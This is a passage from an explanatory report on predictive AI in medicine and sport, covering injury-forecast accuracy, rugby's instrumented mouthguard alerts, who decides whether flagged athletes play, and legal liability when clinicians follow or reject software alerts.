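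On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge fully or partly granted the plaintiffs' requests for documents in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order lets the plaintiffs investigate whether UnitedHealth designed nH Predict to replace physicians' judgment, but it doesn't decide the merits, as HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) notes. In September, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) again denied the central allegations.

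The court had not certified a class by then, so the case did not yet cover patients beyond the named plaintiffs. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to request certification and set the expected date for trial readiness at around December 6, 2027.

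## Can models predict which athletes will be injured?

Unlike a sepsis alert, which concerns someone already in the hospital, an injury alert in sport usually concerns a healthy player who wants to play. She may miss a match because of a false alarm, or a season because of a missed warning. Whether anyone should act on the alert depends first on how accurate the forecast is.

*Machine learning approaches to injury risk prediction in sport* (Leckey, van Dyk and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 38 studies of injury models. Twenty-eight studies used facts that a player can't change, such as age and past injuries, and 22 used tests of muscles, joints and movement. Eleven included players' ratings of how hard a session felt, seven included GPS tracker data, and six included questions about sleep, stress or soreness. The models usually produce a risk score or a yes-or-no forecast for a set period, such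 as the next day, week or season.

Other models estimate how long an injured player will take to recover, or help detect an injury that may have just happened. Good results on those tasks don't show that models can predict new injuries.

### Recovery time and detection

A model that estimates recovery time starts from a known injury. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in sports medicine*, a review of 97 studies by Lindskog, Heder Ternell and colleagues (2026), describes a model that used examinations and MRI scans to predict the recovery of 76 elite soccer players. Its predictions were off by an average of 9.8 days, so a player expected back in three weeks could easily return a week and a half earlier or later. Another model sorted 493 young athletes with concussion into early, typical and delayed recovery, with an AUROC of 0.80.

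Much higher figures come from a conference talk about 40 professional athletes with thigh injuries. Yee reports in *Adding AI to MRI improves return to play classification frameworks* that two existing systems for grading MRI scans had a combined AUROC of 0.984, and that adding AI raised it to 0.993. Sensitivity rose from 96.4% to 98.2%, a difference of less than one athlete in 40. The researchers measured recovery by the date the team physician and rehabilitation staff cleared the player for full training. If they had seen the scan, the model may have partly predicted their decision rather than how the muscle healed.

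Detection models identify injuries that have already happened. One in Lindskog and colleagues' review used brain-wave recordings to identify concussion in 580 athletes, with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 71%. It would miss about one concussion in seven, so a negative result shouldn't clear a player the doctor suspects is concussed. But the doctor can at least examine the player for a concussion, which isn't possible with an injury that hasn't happened yet.

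### How good are forecasts of new injuries?

In the studies Leckey and colleagues reviewed, the reported AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.95, and a third of the values were below 0.70. The models with the highest values are less useful than those values suggest. One reached 0.948 on 2,322 professional ice hockey players, but it predicted whether a player would have any injury or illness during the next season, which gives a team doctor little to act on. The model that reached 0.95 predicted shin pain in 99 military trainees, about a third of whom developed it.

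Logistic regression, the older and simpler method behind Epic's Deterioration Index, beat the machine-learning models in four of the twelve studies that tried it. The margins could be tiny, such as 0.65 against 0.63, which suggests that the data held little predictive information. Lindskog and colleagues point to studies in which machine learning did better. In one, with 41 soccer players, a machine-learning model scored 0.90 and logistic regression 0.50. With so few players, a flexible model can fit the quirks of one squad, and the researchers did not test it on another.

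These examples from Lindskog and colleagues' review show how widely results vary.

| Athletes | Injury forecast | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 40 elite soccer players | Non-contact injury within a month | 0.97 |
| 74 distance runners | Any injury, from daily or weekly data | 0.72 or 0.68 |
| 88 professional soccer players | Non-contact injury that costs playing time | 0.62 |
| 362 Australian rules footballers | Hamstring injury | 0.57 to 0.58 |
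| 791 female soccer and handball players | Knee ligament rupture | 0.63 |
| 2,103 elite basketball players | Leg muscle strain | 0.84 |

The basketball result shows that large studies can also report high figures, but a model with a near-perfect score from 40 players needs testing on other players before a club relies on it. Only four of the 97 studies tested their models on outside data, while 68 tested them only within the original data and 15 did not validate them at all. In one of the four, the AUROC of a model for low bone density fell from 0.89 to 0.74 in new athletes.

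### A test on new players

One of the best recent tests concerns ruptures of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which stabilizes the knee. Researchers in Australia had built a model to predict these ruptures from whether a player had ruptured an ACL before, how hard she pushed off in a jump, and how far her knee moved inward when she hopped. Its AUROC was 0.78 in the original players. In *Can Field-Based Screening Predict ACL Injury Risk in Women Footballers?*, Lima, Collings and colleagues (2026) then tested the model on 320 other women and girls who played soccer or Australian rules football, following them for 18 months.

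The AUROC fell to 0.67, and the model overestimated the players' risk. Only ten players ruptured an ACL without contact, so the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.49 to 0.82, which is too wide to tell whether the model is useless or quite good.

The researchers then combined both groups and added two measures. The AUROC, corrected for testing the model on the same players used to build it, was 0.72, but individual predictions changed considerably when they rebuilt the model on resampled data. Lima and colleagues conclude that the tests may help identify groups at higher risk but are not yet suitable for precise predictions about individual players. They also call the result "72% classification accuracy", which is misleading because AUROC measures how well a model ranks players, not how many it classifies correctly.

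### Why a risk factor can be a poor predictor

Across both groups, players with a previous ACL rupture had roughly three times the odds of a new one (odds ratio 3.37), but only six of these 57 players had a new rupture during the study. A team that flagged all 57 as likely to be injured would have been wrong about 51 of them and would have missed 19 of the 25 players who were injured.

This happens because players without the risk factor greatly outnumber those with it. Each has a lower risk, about 3% compared with 11%, but together they account for most of the injuries. The difference may justify extra strength training for players who have had a rupture, but a doctor can't use it to decide which of them to keep off the field.

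The strength of a risk factor can also vary between groups. A previous rupture had an odds ratio of 8.44 in the first group and 0.87 in the second, where only one of the ten injured players had previously had a rupture. Both figures are very uncertain because so few players were injured. A model that weighted previous rupture heavily based on the first group would have overestimated its effect in the second.

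Some risk factors also look stronger in a study than they would in practice. When Lima and colleagues analyzed leg measurements one at a time, they used the injured leg for players who got hurt and the average of both legs for everyone else. A team can't do this before the season because it doesn't know which leg a player will injure.

### One thousand player-weeks

In a hypothetical example, a squad of 25 players trains and plays for 40 weeks, or 1,000 player-weeks, and has 20 injuries. Each week, a model with 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags players as at risk.

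| | Injured that week | Not injured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 196 | 208 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 784 | 792 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A flagged player's risk of injury is nearly three times the squad's average of 2%, so the model provides some information. But only about 6% of its flags (12 of 208) are right.

If the team rested every flagged player for a week, it would lose 208 player-weeks, or about five players every week. If that rest prevented all 12 injuries, and each would have kept a player out for three weeks, the team would save 36 player-weeks, less than a fifth of what it lost. It would still have the eight injuries the model missed. Resting every flagged player would break even only if the average injury lasted more than 17 weeks.

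A player loses much less time to a lighter training session. If each one were equivalent to losing a tenth of a week, 208 of them would add up to about 21 player-weeks, and the policy would be worthwhile if it prevented at least seven of the 12 injuries. A brief check by a physiotherapist takes less time still, so even this weak forecast may justify one.

The invented model is not unusually bad. *Predicting noncontact injuries of professional football players using machine learning* (Freitas, Mostafa and colleagues, 2025) used GPS data from 34 players at a Portuguese first-division club. The best model had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%. If 2% of player-weeks ended in injury, it would produce about 14 correct flags and 255 false ones in 1,000 player-weeks, so about 5% of its flags would be right.

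### Why these models are hard to test

Injuries are too few to train a reliable model. The median study in Leckey and colleagues' review had 122 athletes and 57 injuries, and most clubs have far fewer athletes. A club could pool several seasons, but players leave and coaches change the training, so the older data may no longer describe the current squad.

Because injuries are rare, a model can also be highly accurate but useless. In the invented squad, a model that never flagged anyone would be right in 98% of player-weeks but would miss every injury. The model in the table would be right in only about 80%, even though it identifies some injuries.

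To give a model more injuries to learn from, researchers often duplicate real ones or create artificial ones that resemble them. This can help, but Leckey and colleagues warn that training on cases too similar to the originals may make the model do worse on new players. If researchers create the artificial cases before setting aside test data, near-copies of the test injuries can end up in the training data and inflate the result. In the study of 88 soccer players, the AUROC was 0.48, no better than guessing, without extra injury cases and about 0.61 with them.

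Splitting the data at random causes a similar problem. If a player's September weeks are in the training data and his October weeks in the test data, a model can score well by learning that this player gets hurt often. A fairer test uses a later season or another team, but *Injury Prediction and Risk Modelling in Team Sports Using Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review, found few studies that separated training and test periods in time. Summaries of a whole season are also risky because they can include the weeks after an injury, when a player runs less because he is hurt. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Muscle Injury Risk in Professional Football* describes a dataset of 96 players that included each player's average workload over the season.

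Researchers don't agree on what counts as an injury. In Leckey and colleagues' review, 13 studies required at least one missed day, while others set the minimum between two and nine days. Nine studies counted injuries that caused no missed time, and two included illnesses. Nearly half of the studies combined contact and non-contact injuries, although a hamstring strain during a sprint and a broken leg from a tackle have little in common. A club's recorded injury rate can also change if it hires a doctor who records minor complaints more carefully.

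If a coach rests a flagged player who then stays healthy, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the rest prevented an injury.

### Does acting on a forecast reduce injuries?

Even a modest forecast could be worthwhile if athletes who used it got hurt less. Lindskog and colleagues found only one study that had used an injury forecast for prevention. In that study, *Association between the use of daily injury risk estimation feedback (I-REF)*, Dandrieux, Navarro and colleagues (2025) offered French track and field athletes a daily estimate of their injury risk for the next day. The athletes could also see the model's AUROC, which averaged 0.63, and how each of their answers had affected the estimate.

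The analysis included 112 of 897 eligible athletes, who filled in about a third of the daily questionnaires over 34 weeks. Athletes who said they used the forecast more to adapt their training did not have significantly fewer days of injury per 1,000 hours of sport. Among the 76 athletes who answered at least 9% of the time, each extra point of use on a 100-point scale was associated with about 2% fewer days of injury. However, the researchers repeated the analysis at every possible minimum response rate, which made a significant result more likely to arise by chance.

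All the athletes had access to the forecast, so the study had no comparison group. Those who adapted their training most may have been more careful in general. Dandrieux and colleagues also did not record how the athletes changed their training, and some may have trained harder after seeing a low risk.

A randomized trial tested a simpler method than machine-learning forecasting and found no detectable benefit. The method uses the acute:chronic workload ratio, a popular measure of risk that compares an athlete's recent training with her training over a longer period, on the theory that sudden increases cause injuries. In *Does load management using the acute:chronic workload ratio prevent health problems?* (2020), Dalen-Lorentsen, Bjørneboe and colleagues randomly assigned 34 elite youth soccer teams, with 482 players, either to plan their training by this ratio or to train as usual. Coaches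 in the first group used commercial athlete-management software for a ten-month season. Their players were about as likely to report health problems as the others (relative risk 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.12).

A larger trial in track and field includes a machine-learning forecast, but its design can't isolate the forecast's effect. Iatropoulos, Dandrieux and Blanco (2025) published the protocol, *Effect of an unsupervised multidomain intervention integrating education, exercises, psychological techniques*. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Effect of an unsupervised multi domain intervention on injury risk reduction*, lists 643 participants in two groups. One gets the forecast together with educational videos, exercises and techniques for managing stress, while the other trains normally. If the first group has fewer injuries, the exercises alone could be the reason.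 To measure the forecast's effect, the researchers would need a third group that gets everything except the forecast.

Preventing injuries may not require predicting them. *Universal prevention through a digital health platform reduces injury incidence* (2022) reports a randomized trial in youth track and field in which offering prevention to everyone reduced injuries. When a measure is easy and safe, giving it to the whole squad also reaches the players whose injuries a model would miss. A forecast is most useful for choosing who gets a more burdensome measure, such as a week of rest, but false alarms also do the most harm in those cases.

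### Claims of fewer injuries

Publicity about injury prediction often mixes up different numbers. The headline of 新浪网's *巴黎圣日耳曼AI伤病预警系统提前14天预警、准确率92%* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, credits the soccer club Paris Saint-Germain with a system that warns of injuries 14 days ahead with 92% accuracy. In the text, however, 92% is the probability of injury the system gave in a scenario involving a tendon tear. As with a sepsis score, checking whether that probability was right would require the outcomes of many players with similar scores.

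A vendor's claim that a club had fewer injuries after buying its software is also weak evidence. Suppose a club's injuries fall from 25 in one season to 18 in the next, a drop of 28%. If the underlying risk had not changed and injuries occurred independently, chance alone would produce a change at least that large, up or down, about a third of the time. A club is also more likely to buy such software after an unusually bad season, and injuries would probably have fallen after that anyway. The club may also have hired new medical staff or played fewer matches.

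A vendor could support a claim of accuracy by storing every forecast before the week begins, at clubs whose data it did not use to build the model, and then publishing all the hits, misses and false alarms. The vendor would need a different test to show that the software prevents injuries: a trial in which many teams collect the same data but only a randomly chosen half see the forecasts. People who don't know which teams saw the forecasts should decide what counts as an injury. The vendor should also report how many days players missed through precautionary rest, because any team can reduce its injuries by playing its athletes less.

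## Who decides whether a flagged athlete plays?

Even a weak injury forecast can keep a player out of a match if the coach, who picks the team, believes it. The athlete knows how the injury feels and bears most of the consequences. A physiotherapist, or an athletic trainer in US college sport, runs the rehabilitation, and the team doctor judges how well the injury has healed. A performance analyst manages the tracking data and often the software that produces the forecast. The professional club or college employs most of these people.

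The team doctor has a legal and ethical duty to protect the athlete's health, but also works for an organization that may want the player back quickly. Yung, Ardern and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Clinicians to Improve the Decision-Making Process*, call this a dual allegiance. Some coaches in the research they review believed that clinicians delay athletes' return unnecessarily, though the studies are few and small. In one study, athletes tended to choose the medically safe option unless it meant losing something they felt they had to keep, such as a starting place.

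### Scores on the coach's screen

Suppose the club's software flags a winger on Thursday, and the coach and doctor see the flag at the same time. The coach leaves her out of Saturday's match without anyone examining her. She is probably healthy, since about 94% of the flags in the hypothetical squad described earlier were false alarms. A coach can drop a player without a medical reason, so the doctor had no say in whether she played.

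A low score can cause the opposite problem. A defender's hamstring still hurts when she sprints, and the doctor wants her to rest for another week. The software puts her risk of injury at 2%, and the club's sporting director asks why she needs to rest when the score is so low. If the model's data don't include the pain, the doctor has good grounds to disagree with the score, but now has to defend the decision to her employer.

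A club can reduce both risks by sending scores to the medical staff first. The staff can then tell the coach only whether the player is fit for full training, modified training or rehabilitation.

### Three steps to a return-to-play decision

One of the best-known frameworks for these decisions is the Strategic Assessment of Risk and Risk Tolerance, or StARRT. It has three steps.

1. Assess the health of the injured tissue from symptoms, medical history, examination and tests.
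2. Assess the stress that the sport will put on it, which depends on the sport and the level of play.
3. Consider what changes the acceptable risk, such as the importance of the match, money and pressure from other people.

The athlete can return if the risk from the first two steps is below the level judged acceptable in the third. Yung and colleagues list the importance of the match and the financial cost under the second step, but these fit better under the third because neither puts strain on a knee.

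Yung and colleagues give the example of a soccer player early in her career who had knee ligament surgery six months ago. She wants to play soon to earn a contract extension but fears another injury. Suppose a model estimates her risk of a new rupture at 6% if she returns now and 4% if she waits two months (invented figures). The score helps with the first two steps, but it can't settle whether the contract is worth two extra percentage points of risk. She might reasonably accept that extra risk for the contract but not for a preseason friendly. The score also can't settle whether her tolerance for risk should count for more than the club's.

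A model's estimate of reinjury risk may not apply to a flagged athlete. These models are usually trained on data from athletes who returned to play, most of whom a clinician had cleared. If the flagged athlete hasn't passed the tests they passed, her risk could be much higher than theirs.

The tests are also of uncertain value. Clinicians often require the injured leg to perform at least 90% as well as the other one, but Yung and colleagues found little scientific evidence for that cutoff. The uninjured leg can also be weaker than before the injury for up to two years after surgery. If a player used to hop 150 centimeters on either leg and now hops 110 on the injured leg and 120 on the other, she passes with 92%, although her hop on the injured leg is more than a quarter shorter than it was. A model that uses this percentage as an input will have the same flaw.

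Yung and colleagues recommend that the athlete, clinician and coach share the decision, because each may know something the others have missed. But a shared discussion also gives the coach a chance to press for an early return. The coach can help most in the second and third steps, for instance by saying how many minutes the player would have to play, but has no comparable expertise on whether the ligament has healed.

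### Pressure from coaches, and rules against it

For *Pressure on Sports Medicine Clinicians to Prematurely Return Collegiate Athletes to Play After Concussion* (2015), Kroshus and colleagues surveyed 789 athletic trainers and 111 team physicians at 530 US colleges. Coaches had pressed 53.7% of them to clear an athlete too early, by the clinicians' own account, and athletes had pressed 64.4%. The survey does not show how often clinicians gave in. Only about half of the invited colleges took part, and the figures cover only concussion.

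In 2016, the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs most US college sport, introduced a rule on independent medical care. The rule requires colleges to affirm that primary athletics health care providers, meaning team physicians and athletic trainers, have "unchallengeable autonomous authority" over medical management and return-to-play decisions.

Many colleges seem not to have followed the rule. The National Athletic Trainers' Association surveyed about 1,800 college athletic trainers in 2019, and only about half said their college complied. More than a third said coaches influenced the hiring and firing of medical staff, and nearly a fifth said a coach had played an athlete whom the medical staff had ruled out. Trainers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true rates could be lower. The rule relies on each college to set up its own safeguards,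 and a trainer who reports a breach may be reporting her own employer.

In addition, the NCAA rule only forbids a coach to play an athlete the doctor has ruled out. It doesn't require the coach to play one the doctor has cleared, so it wouldn't help the flagged winger.

In elite rugby union, more of the enforcement happens during the match. A player with a suspected concussion leaves the field for a 12-minute assessment while a substitute takes his place. Under World Rugby's *HIA Procedures, Frequently Asked Questions*, coaches can't request this assessment or question a request for one. Once the referee has acknowledged a request from a team's medical staff, the staff can't withdraw it. If a player won't cooperate, the doctors presume he has a concussion and he is out of the match.

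A match day doctor, separate from the team doctor, watches the assessment. After discussing a disputed case at length with the team doctor, the match day doctor can remove the player on her own authority. However, each competition decides whether this doctor must be independent and what counts as independent.

Before rugby introduced temporary substitutes and standard assessments, 56% of players who turned out to have a concussion had returned to play the same day. World Rugby, the sport's governing body, puts the current figure below 8%. Greater awareness of concussion may explain part of the drop.

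### The mouthguard alert

Since January 2024, elite rugby has also used instrumented mouthguards, with sensors that measure how sharply a player's head moves and rotates. World Rugby's *Match Day* guidance sets the alert threshold at 75g for men and 65g for women (1g is the acceleration due to gravity), together with a rotational acceleration of 4,500 radians per second squared for both. In *Concussion Working Group Update* (2025), Éanna Falvey, World Rugby's chief medical officer, lists a lower threshold of 55g for elite women's domestic rugby.

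The alert turns the match day doctor's screen red and shows the player's name, the time and the two measurements. The doctor checks that the alert is current and above the threshold, then tells the match officials and the team doctor that the player must come off. She can't overrule the alert just because the player looks well. The doctors have more discretion once the player is off.

| Stage | Who decides | Room for judgment |
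|---|---|---|
| Alert | Match day doctor | Checks that the alert is valid, then must remove the player |
| 12-minute assessment | Usually the team doctor, with the match day doctor watching | Can keep the player off on any suspicion, even after a normal result |
| Abnormal result | Team doctor, in consultation with the match day doctor | Can overrule it only if something other than a head injury explains it, and must record the reason |
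| Player back on the field | Match day doctor | Can order another assessment or remove the player |
| Tests later that day and after 36 to 48 hours | Team doctor | Both must be normal to rule out concussion, and overruling the last one needs the match day doctor's agreement |

A rugby doctor must give a reason to put a player at risk, but not to keep him off. Hannah Weir, the night doctor in the invented hospital case, could accept a sepsis alert with one tap but needed her senior's approval to decline it. The mouthguard alert also requires an examination rather than a treatment. After a false alarm, the team loses the player for 12 minutes, during which a substitute takes his place.

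For a few months in 2024, doctors had some choice about whether to remove a flagged player immediately. Alerts were reaching them late, so World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguard (iMG) update* allowed a doctor to check the player on the field and let him continue until a full assessment at half-time or full-time. According to World Rugby's *Players Matters* (2024), immediate removal resumed once the manufacturer had strengthened the signal.

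At the 2025 Women's World Cup, the mouthguards also flashed after a large impact, and referees stopped play when they saw the light, according to the BBC's *Flashing mouthguards to indicate HIA at World Cup*. A coach can't quietly ignore an alert that the referee has seen. However, removing players promptly doesn't give doctors more time to assess them. The agenda in Smith's *Player Welfare updates* (2025) includes the need for two match day doctors because of the mouthguard work.

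### How many alerts lead to a concussion diagnosis?

World Rugby chose the thresholds partly to produce about one alert per match, because players and coaches might reject the system if it removed too many people. In 2024, 99 men's matches in the Six Nations and Super Rugby produced 66 alerts, or two every three matches. Falvey counted 15 in 72 women's club matches, or about one every five, when the aim was one every two. The shortfall helps explain why the threshold is lower for women's domestic rugby.

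The best figure on how often a failed head injury assessment follows an alert comes from the 2024 men's Six Nations. RugbyPass' *World Rugby reveal plans to improve tech for identifying concussion* (2024) reports 13 alerts, after which three players failed their assessments. That is 23%, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 50%. The number of confirmed concussions among the 13 could be higher or lower than three, because an abnormal result during the match supports a suspicion of concussion without confirming it, and a player who passes may still develop symptoms a day or two later.

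The alert also misses concussions. The Washington Post quotes Falvey as saying that concussions happen roughly once every two games, which would mean seven or eight in the tournament's 15 matches. If the three players who failed were the only flagged players with a concussion, the alerts caught fewer than half. World Rugby's *Instrumented Mouthguard (IMG) protocol for Match Day Doctors* tells doctors to act on visible signs and symptoms whether or not an alert appears.

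The most important number is how many concussions the alerts catch that doctors would have missed. *Head kinematics associated with off field* (Allan, 2024) reports that nobody recognizes about 20% of concussions in elite men's rugby on the field. In about two-thirds of those cases, a later video review found signs that staff had missed. An alert could prompt an assessment for these players, but the Six Nations count doesn't show how many of the 13 would have come off anyway.

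Some of the evidence behind the alerts has the same weakness as a sepsis score trained on doctors' orders. Allan's study, which helped inform the 2024 policy, tested which head movements predicted a player's removal for assessment. *Peak Power* tested other impact measures the same way, using 30 removals of men and 28 of women. A removal usually means somebody had already noticed a problem, so a measure that predicts removals well may not be the best for finding players whose problems nobody noticed. To test that, researchers would need to include concussions that doctors diagnosed only after the match.

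The mouthguard alert, which leads to a mandatory assessment, indicates that the player's head has just undergone a large acceleration, rather than forecasting an injury. The doctor can then test the player's memory, balance and symptoms. No such test can check a forecast of a muscle injury next week, so mandatory removal is much easier to justify for a mouthguard alert than for a muscle injury forecast.

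World Rugby treats its newer flag for repeated impacts differently. Its *Players Matters* (2026) describes a weekly count that flags men with more than 36 moderate head impacts in three weeks and women with more than 23. The count is meant to measure exposure, not predict injury. Medical and performance staff review the case together, check for symptoms and tell the player. Staff don't have to rest the player, because someone who plays every minute needs a different remedy from someone who tackles badly.

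World Rugby also states that the flag does not affect selection, but the organization's rules can't guarantee that. Each team receives charts showing which players have the most impacts. A coach who sees the charts could drop a player without giving a reason, or a club could consider her count when deciding whether to renew her contract.

### Consent and control of the data

Mouthguards are not compulsory, and about 85% of players in the men's game wear them, according to eNCA's *Women's Rugby World Cup to adopt flashing mouthguards to signal head impact*. But a player without one who comes off with a suspected concussion can't return to that match, even if the 12-minute assessment would have cleared him. World Rugby reasons that he lacks the protection of the alerts and needs more cautious treatment. It also introduced the rule to raise mouthguard use above 70%, according to its *Players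 Matters* (2025).

A player can therefore refuse the data collection, but he risks missing most of a match, and his team risks losing him. Refusing also doesn't keep him out of the count of repeated impacts. If a player has no valid record for a match, World Rugby estimates his number of impacts with a model trained on more than 21,000 player-matches. There is a good medical reason for this, since a match without a mouthguard would otherwise look like a match without impacts. But a club can then receive an estimate for a player who chose not to be measured.

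Particle News' *World Rugby rolls out LED flashing mouthguards for Womens World Cup* reports that World Rugby treats the mouthguard readings as confidential medical data and that any future sharing would require the player's consent. This protects players from broadcasters and the public, but a player may worry more about their employer. *Smart Mouthguards and Data Ethics* (2024) notes that the readings can build up into a profile of a player's collisions over a month, a year or longer. A doctor could use that profile to protect the player, but a club could also use it to decide that the player is a poor investment.

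Players' unions can negotiate limits on such uses. The 2017 collective agreement between the National Basketball Association and its players let a player refuse to wear a sensor and gave him access to all his own data. Teams could use the data for health, performance and tactics, but not in contract negotiations or trades, and an arbitrator could fine a team up to $250,000 for breaking this rule. But a breach would be hard to prove, because an executive who has seen a high risk score can offer a lower salary without mentioning it.

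World Rugby has recognized agreements on players' workload in the English and French professional leagues, and South Africa has a new collective agreement. Similar agreements could specify who at a club may see a player's impact count or injury score, and whether the player sees it first.

### Do sports clinicians defer to scores?

There appears to be no published experiment measuring how many team doctors or physiotherapists follow a wrong injury score. Few of the studies that Lindskog and colleagues reviewed tested a model in clinicians' routine work. Most measured how well a model predicted or detected something, which doesn't show what a clinician would do with the result.

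The hospital experiments may not show how sports clinicians would respond to a score. A physiotherapist who sees a player every day knows her far better than a night doctor knows a patient two floors away, which should make a wrong score easier to reject. But the physiotherapist may also face pressure from a coach waiting for a decision, which a hospital doctor seldom does. An experiment could give sports clinicians the same injured players to assess, with randomly assigned right or wrong scores, and tell half of the clinicians that the coach has seen the score too. If that half followed wrong scores more often, clubs would have a strong reason to show scores to medical staff first.

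Doctors have to remove a player after a mouthguard alert, so rugby's mouthguard records can't show whether they defer to the alert at that point. The records might show whether it influences the decision that follows. A doctor who knows that a player has just had a 90g impact may be more suspicious of a borderline memory test result, and may be right to be. Records from the months in 2024 when doctors could let a player continue after checking him on the field would be especially useful. If World Rugby published how many players doctors let continue, and how many of those were later diagnosed with concussion, researchers could see how well doctors judged when to set an alert aside.

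## Who is held responsible when a patient is harmed?

When a patient is harmed after an alert, the legal dispute is usually about negligence. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that a patient in the United States has to prove that the person or company they are suing had a duty of care toward them, breached that duty by failing to meet the expected standard, and injured them as a result. Germany uses broadly the same test.

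A doctor owes a duty to a patient she is treating, so most disputes are about whether she breached that duty and whether the breach caused the harm. US courts traditionally judged a doctor by what others in her specialty customarily did. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a newer standard from 2024, under which customary practice can itself fall short of competent care. If every doctor on a ward dismisses sepsis alerts unread, that habit is a weaker defense under the newer standard.

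### One alert, four outcomes

Hannah Weir, the night doctor in the invented hospital case, accepted a sepsis alert about a man whose fast pulse came from a loose pain pump. Her legal position would depend on whether she accepted the alert and whether it was right.

A clinician who follows a correct sepsis alert and treats the patient is probably not liable if he dies anyway, because treatment was a reasonable choice. She could still be liable for a separate mistake, such as overlooking a recorded allergy.

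**She follows a wrong alert.** The man has no infection, and the antibiotic causes a severe reaction that nobody could have foreseen. The treatment caused the injury, so the remaining question is whether she breached her duty of care. The false alarm doesn't prove that she did, since most sepsis alerts are false and treating a 13% risk can be reasonable. His lawyer would argue that she never phoned the nurse and misread the score. Her lawyer would reply that she was with a bleeding patient and that nobody had explained the score to her.

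**Weir rejects a correct alert.** The man has sepsis and dies after a delay in treatment. Weir may still have acted reasonably if she examined him and found a convincing explanation for his pulse. In most US courts, his family must also prove that the delay more likely than not caused his death. If, hypothetically, 15 of every 100 such patients died with prompt treatment and 18 died with late treatment, the delay would account for only three of the 18 deaths, or 17%, and the claim would fail. Some states, however, allow compensation for a lost chance of survival.

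**She rejects a wrong alert.** The man didn't need antibiotics, so going without them does him no harm and he has nothing to sue over. Her rejection of an alert may reach a court if it was mistaken, but almost never if it was correct.

A missing alert can also lead to a legal claim. Mello describes a hypothetical patient, Mr. Park, whose nurse uses a tool that alerts her when a patient's predicted risk of sepsis is 25% or more. His other illnesses and recent surgery make his vital signs unusual, no alert appears, and he dies of sepsis. Before the hospital had the tool, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift. The hospital may be more at fault than the nurse if it let the tool replace that screening. But Mr. Park's family would need to show that the older, less accurate method would have caught the sepsis in time.

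Team doctors face the same general test, though no court appears to have published a judgment about an injury forecast. A doctor who clears a flagged player isn't negligent merely because the player then gets hurt. A court would consider the examination, what the doctor told the player, and whether a competent team doctor could have made the same decision. Causation would often be hard to prove, because the player might have torn the same muscle a week later even after resting on Saturday. But in rugby, a doctor who left a player on the field after a mouthguard alert would have broken a written rule and would have to justify that.

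### Clinician, hospital and manufacturer

A patient can sue more than one party, and each claim has its own difficulties.

| Defendant | What the patient might allege | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | She unreasonably followed or dismissed the alert | Showing that she should have known the score was unreliable for this patient |
| Hospital | It chose a careless threshold, neglected the software or failed to train staff | Showing that this failure, and not only the clinician's decision, caused the harm |
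| Manufacturer | It designed the software badly or made misleading claims about it | Identifying a specific flaw and usually a safer design, when a court may not treat software as a product at all |

Mello and Guha cite *Lowe v. Cerner* as an example of a claim against a manufacturer that survived. Doctors believed they had scheduled a medication when they hadn't, and the court accepted the argument that the software's interface was defective. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope.

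When Epic designs a sepsis model and the hospital trains it, as at Mass General Brigham, it can be hard to tell who is at fault for an error. If the model misses a patient whose score was just below the threshold, the cause could be Epic's design, the hospital's data or the hospital's choice of threshold. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to settle this in advance with contract clauses that make the developer pay for errors in the output and the hospital pay for errors in how it uses the tool.

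In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says that health care providers are the liable party in most US states. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. He was speaking of AI in general, and there are too few rulings on clinical software to show that courts are treating it the same way.

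### Very few real cases

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some outside health care. No court appears to have published a judgment on whether a clinician was negligent in following or rejecting a predictive alert. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict concerns a forecast, but its surviving claims are for breach of contract.

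The closest well-known ruling is about screening software. Joshua Sampson, 29, went to an Alabama clinic in 2015 because his father had died of an inherited heart defect. Clinic staff measured his heart on an ultrasound, and software from HeartWise classified the measurements as normal. He died within weeks from a different inherited heart condition. According to Justia's *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, one of the doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson's death.

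In 2023, Alabama's highest court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise, partly because its license left the final medical decisions to the doctors. But the court revived a fraud claim against the company because there was evidence that Sampson had relied on its promotional material. It also revived the negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors, only because nobody had properly presented them to the lower court. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how carefully doctors must check software output.

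A manufacturer can benefit from promising that clinicians remain in charge. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, written from a law firm's perspective, suggests that companies could reduce their legal risk by describing AI tools as an adjunct to independent medical judgment. A company can describe its tool this way without knowing whether the clinicians who use it have the time or information to judge independently.

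Other cases involve sepsis but apparently not AI. Capozzola and Terrence report that an Arkansas judge awarded a patient more than $2 million after a nurse failed to code his symptoms as "Code Sepsis." The court found both the nursing staff and the attending physician negligent. In Wales, a woman complained that staff had recorded her mother's NEWS score incorrectly and that a higher score should have triggered the sepsis protocol. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2026) did not uphold the complaint.

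Doctors seem to rarely seek legal advice about AI. *Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports 46 AI-related cases in two years on the helpline of an organization that defends about 95% of Canada's practicing physicians.

### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue a manufacturer. It expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, although a substantial update may count as a new product.

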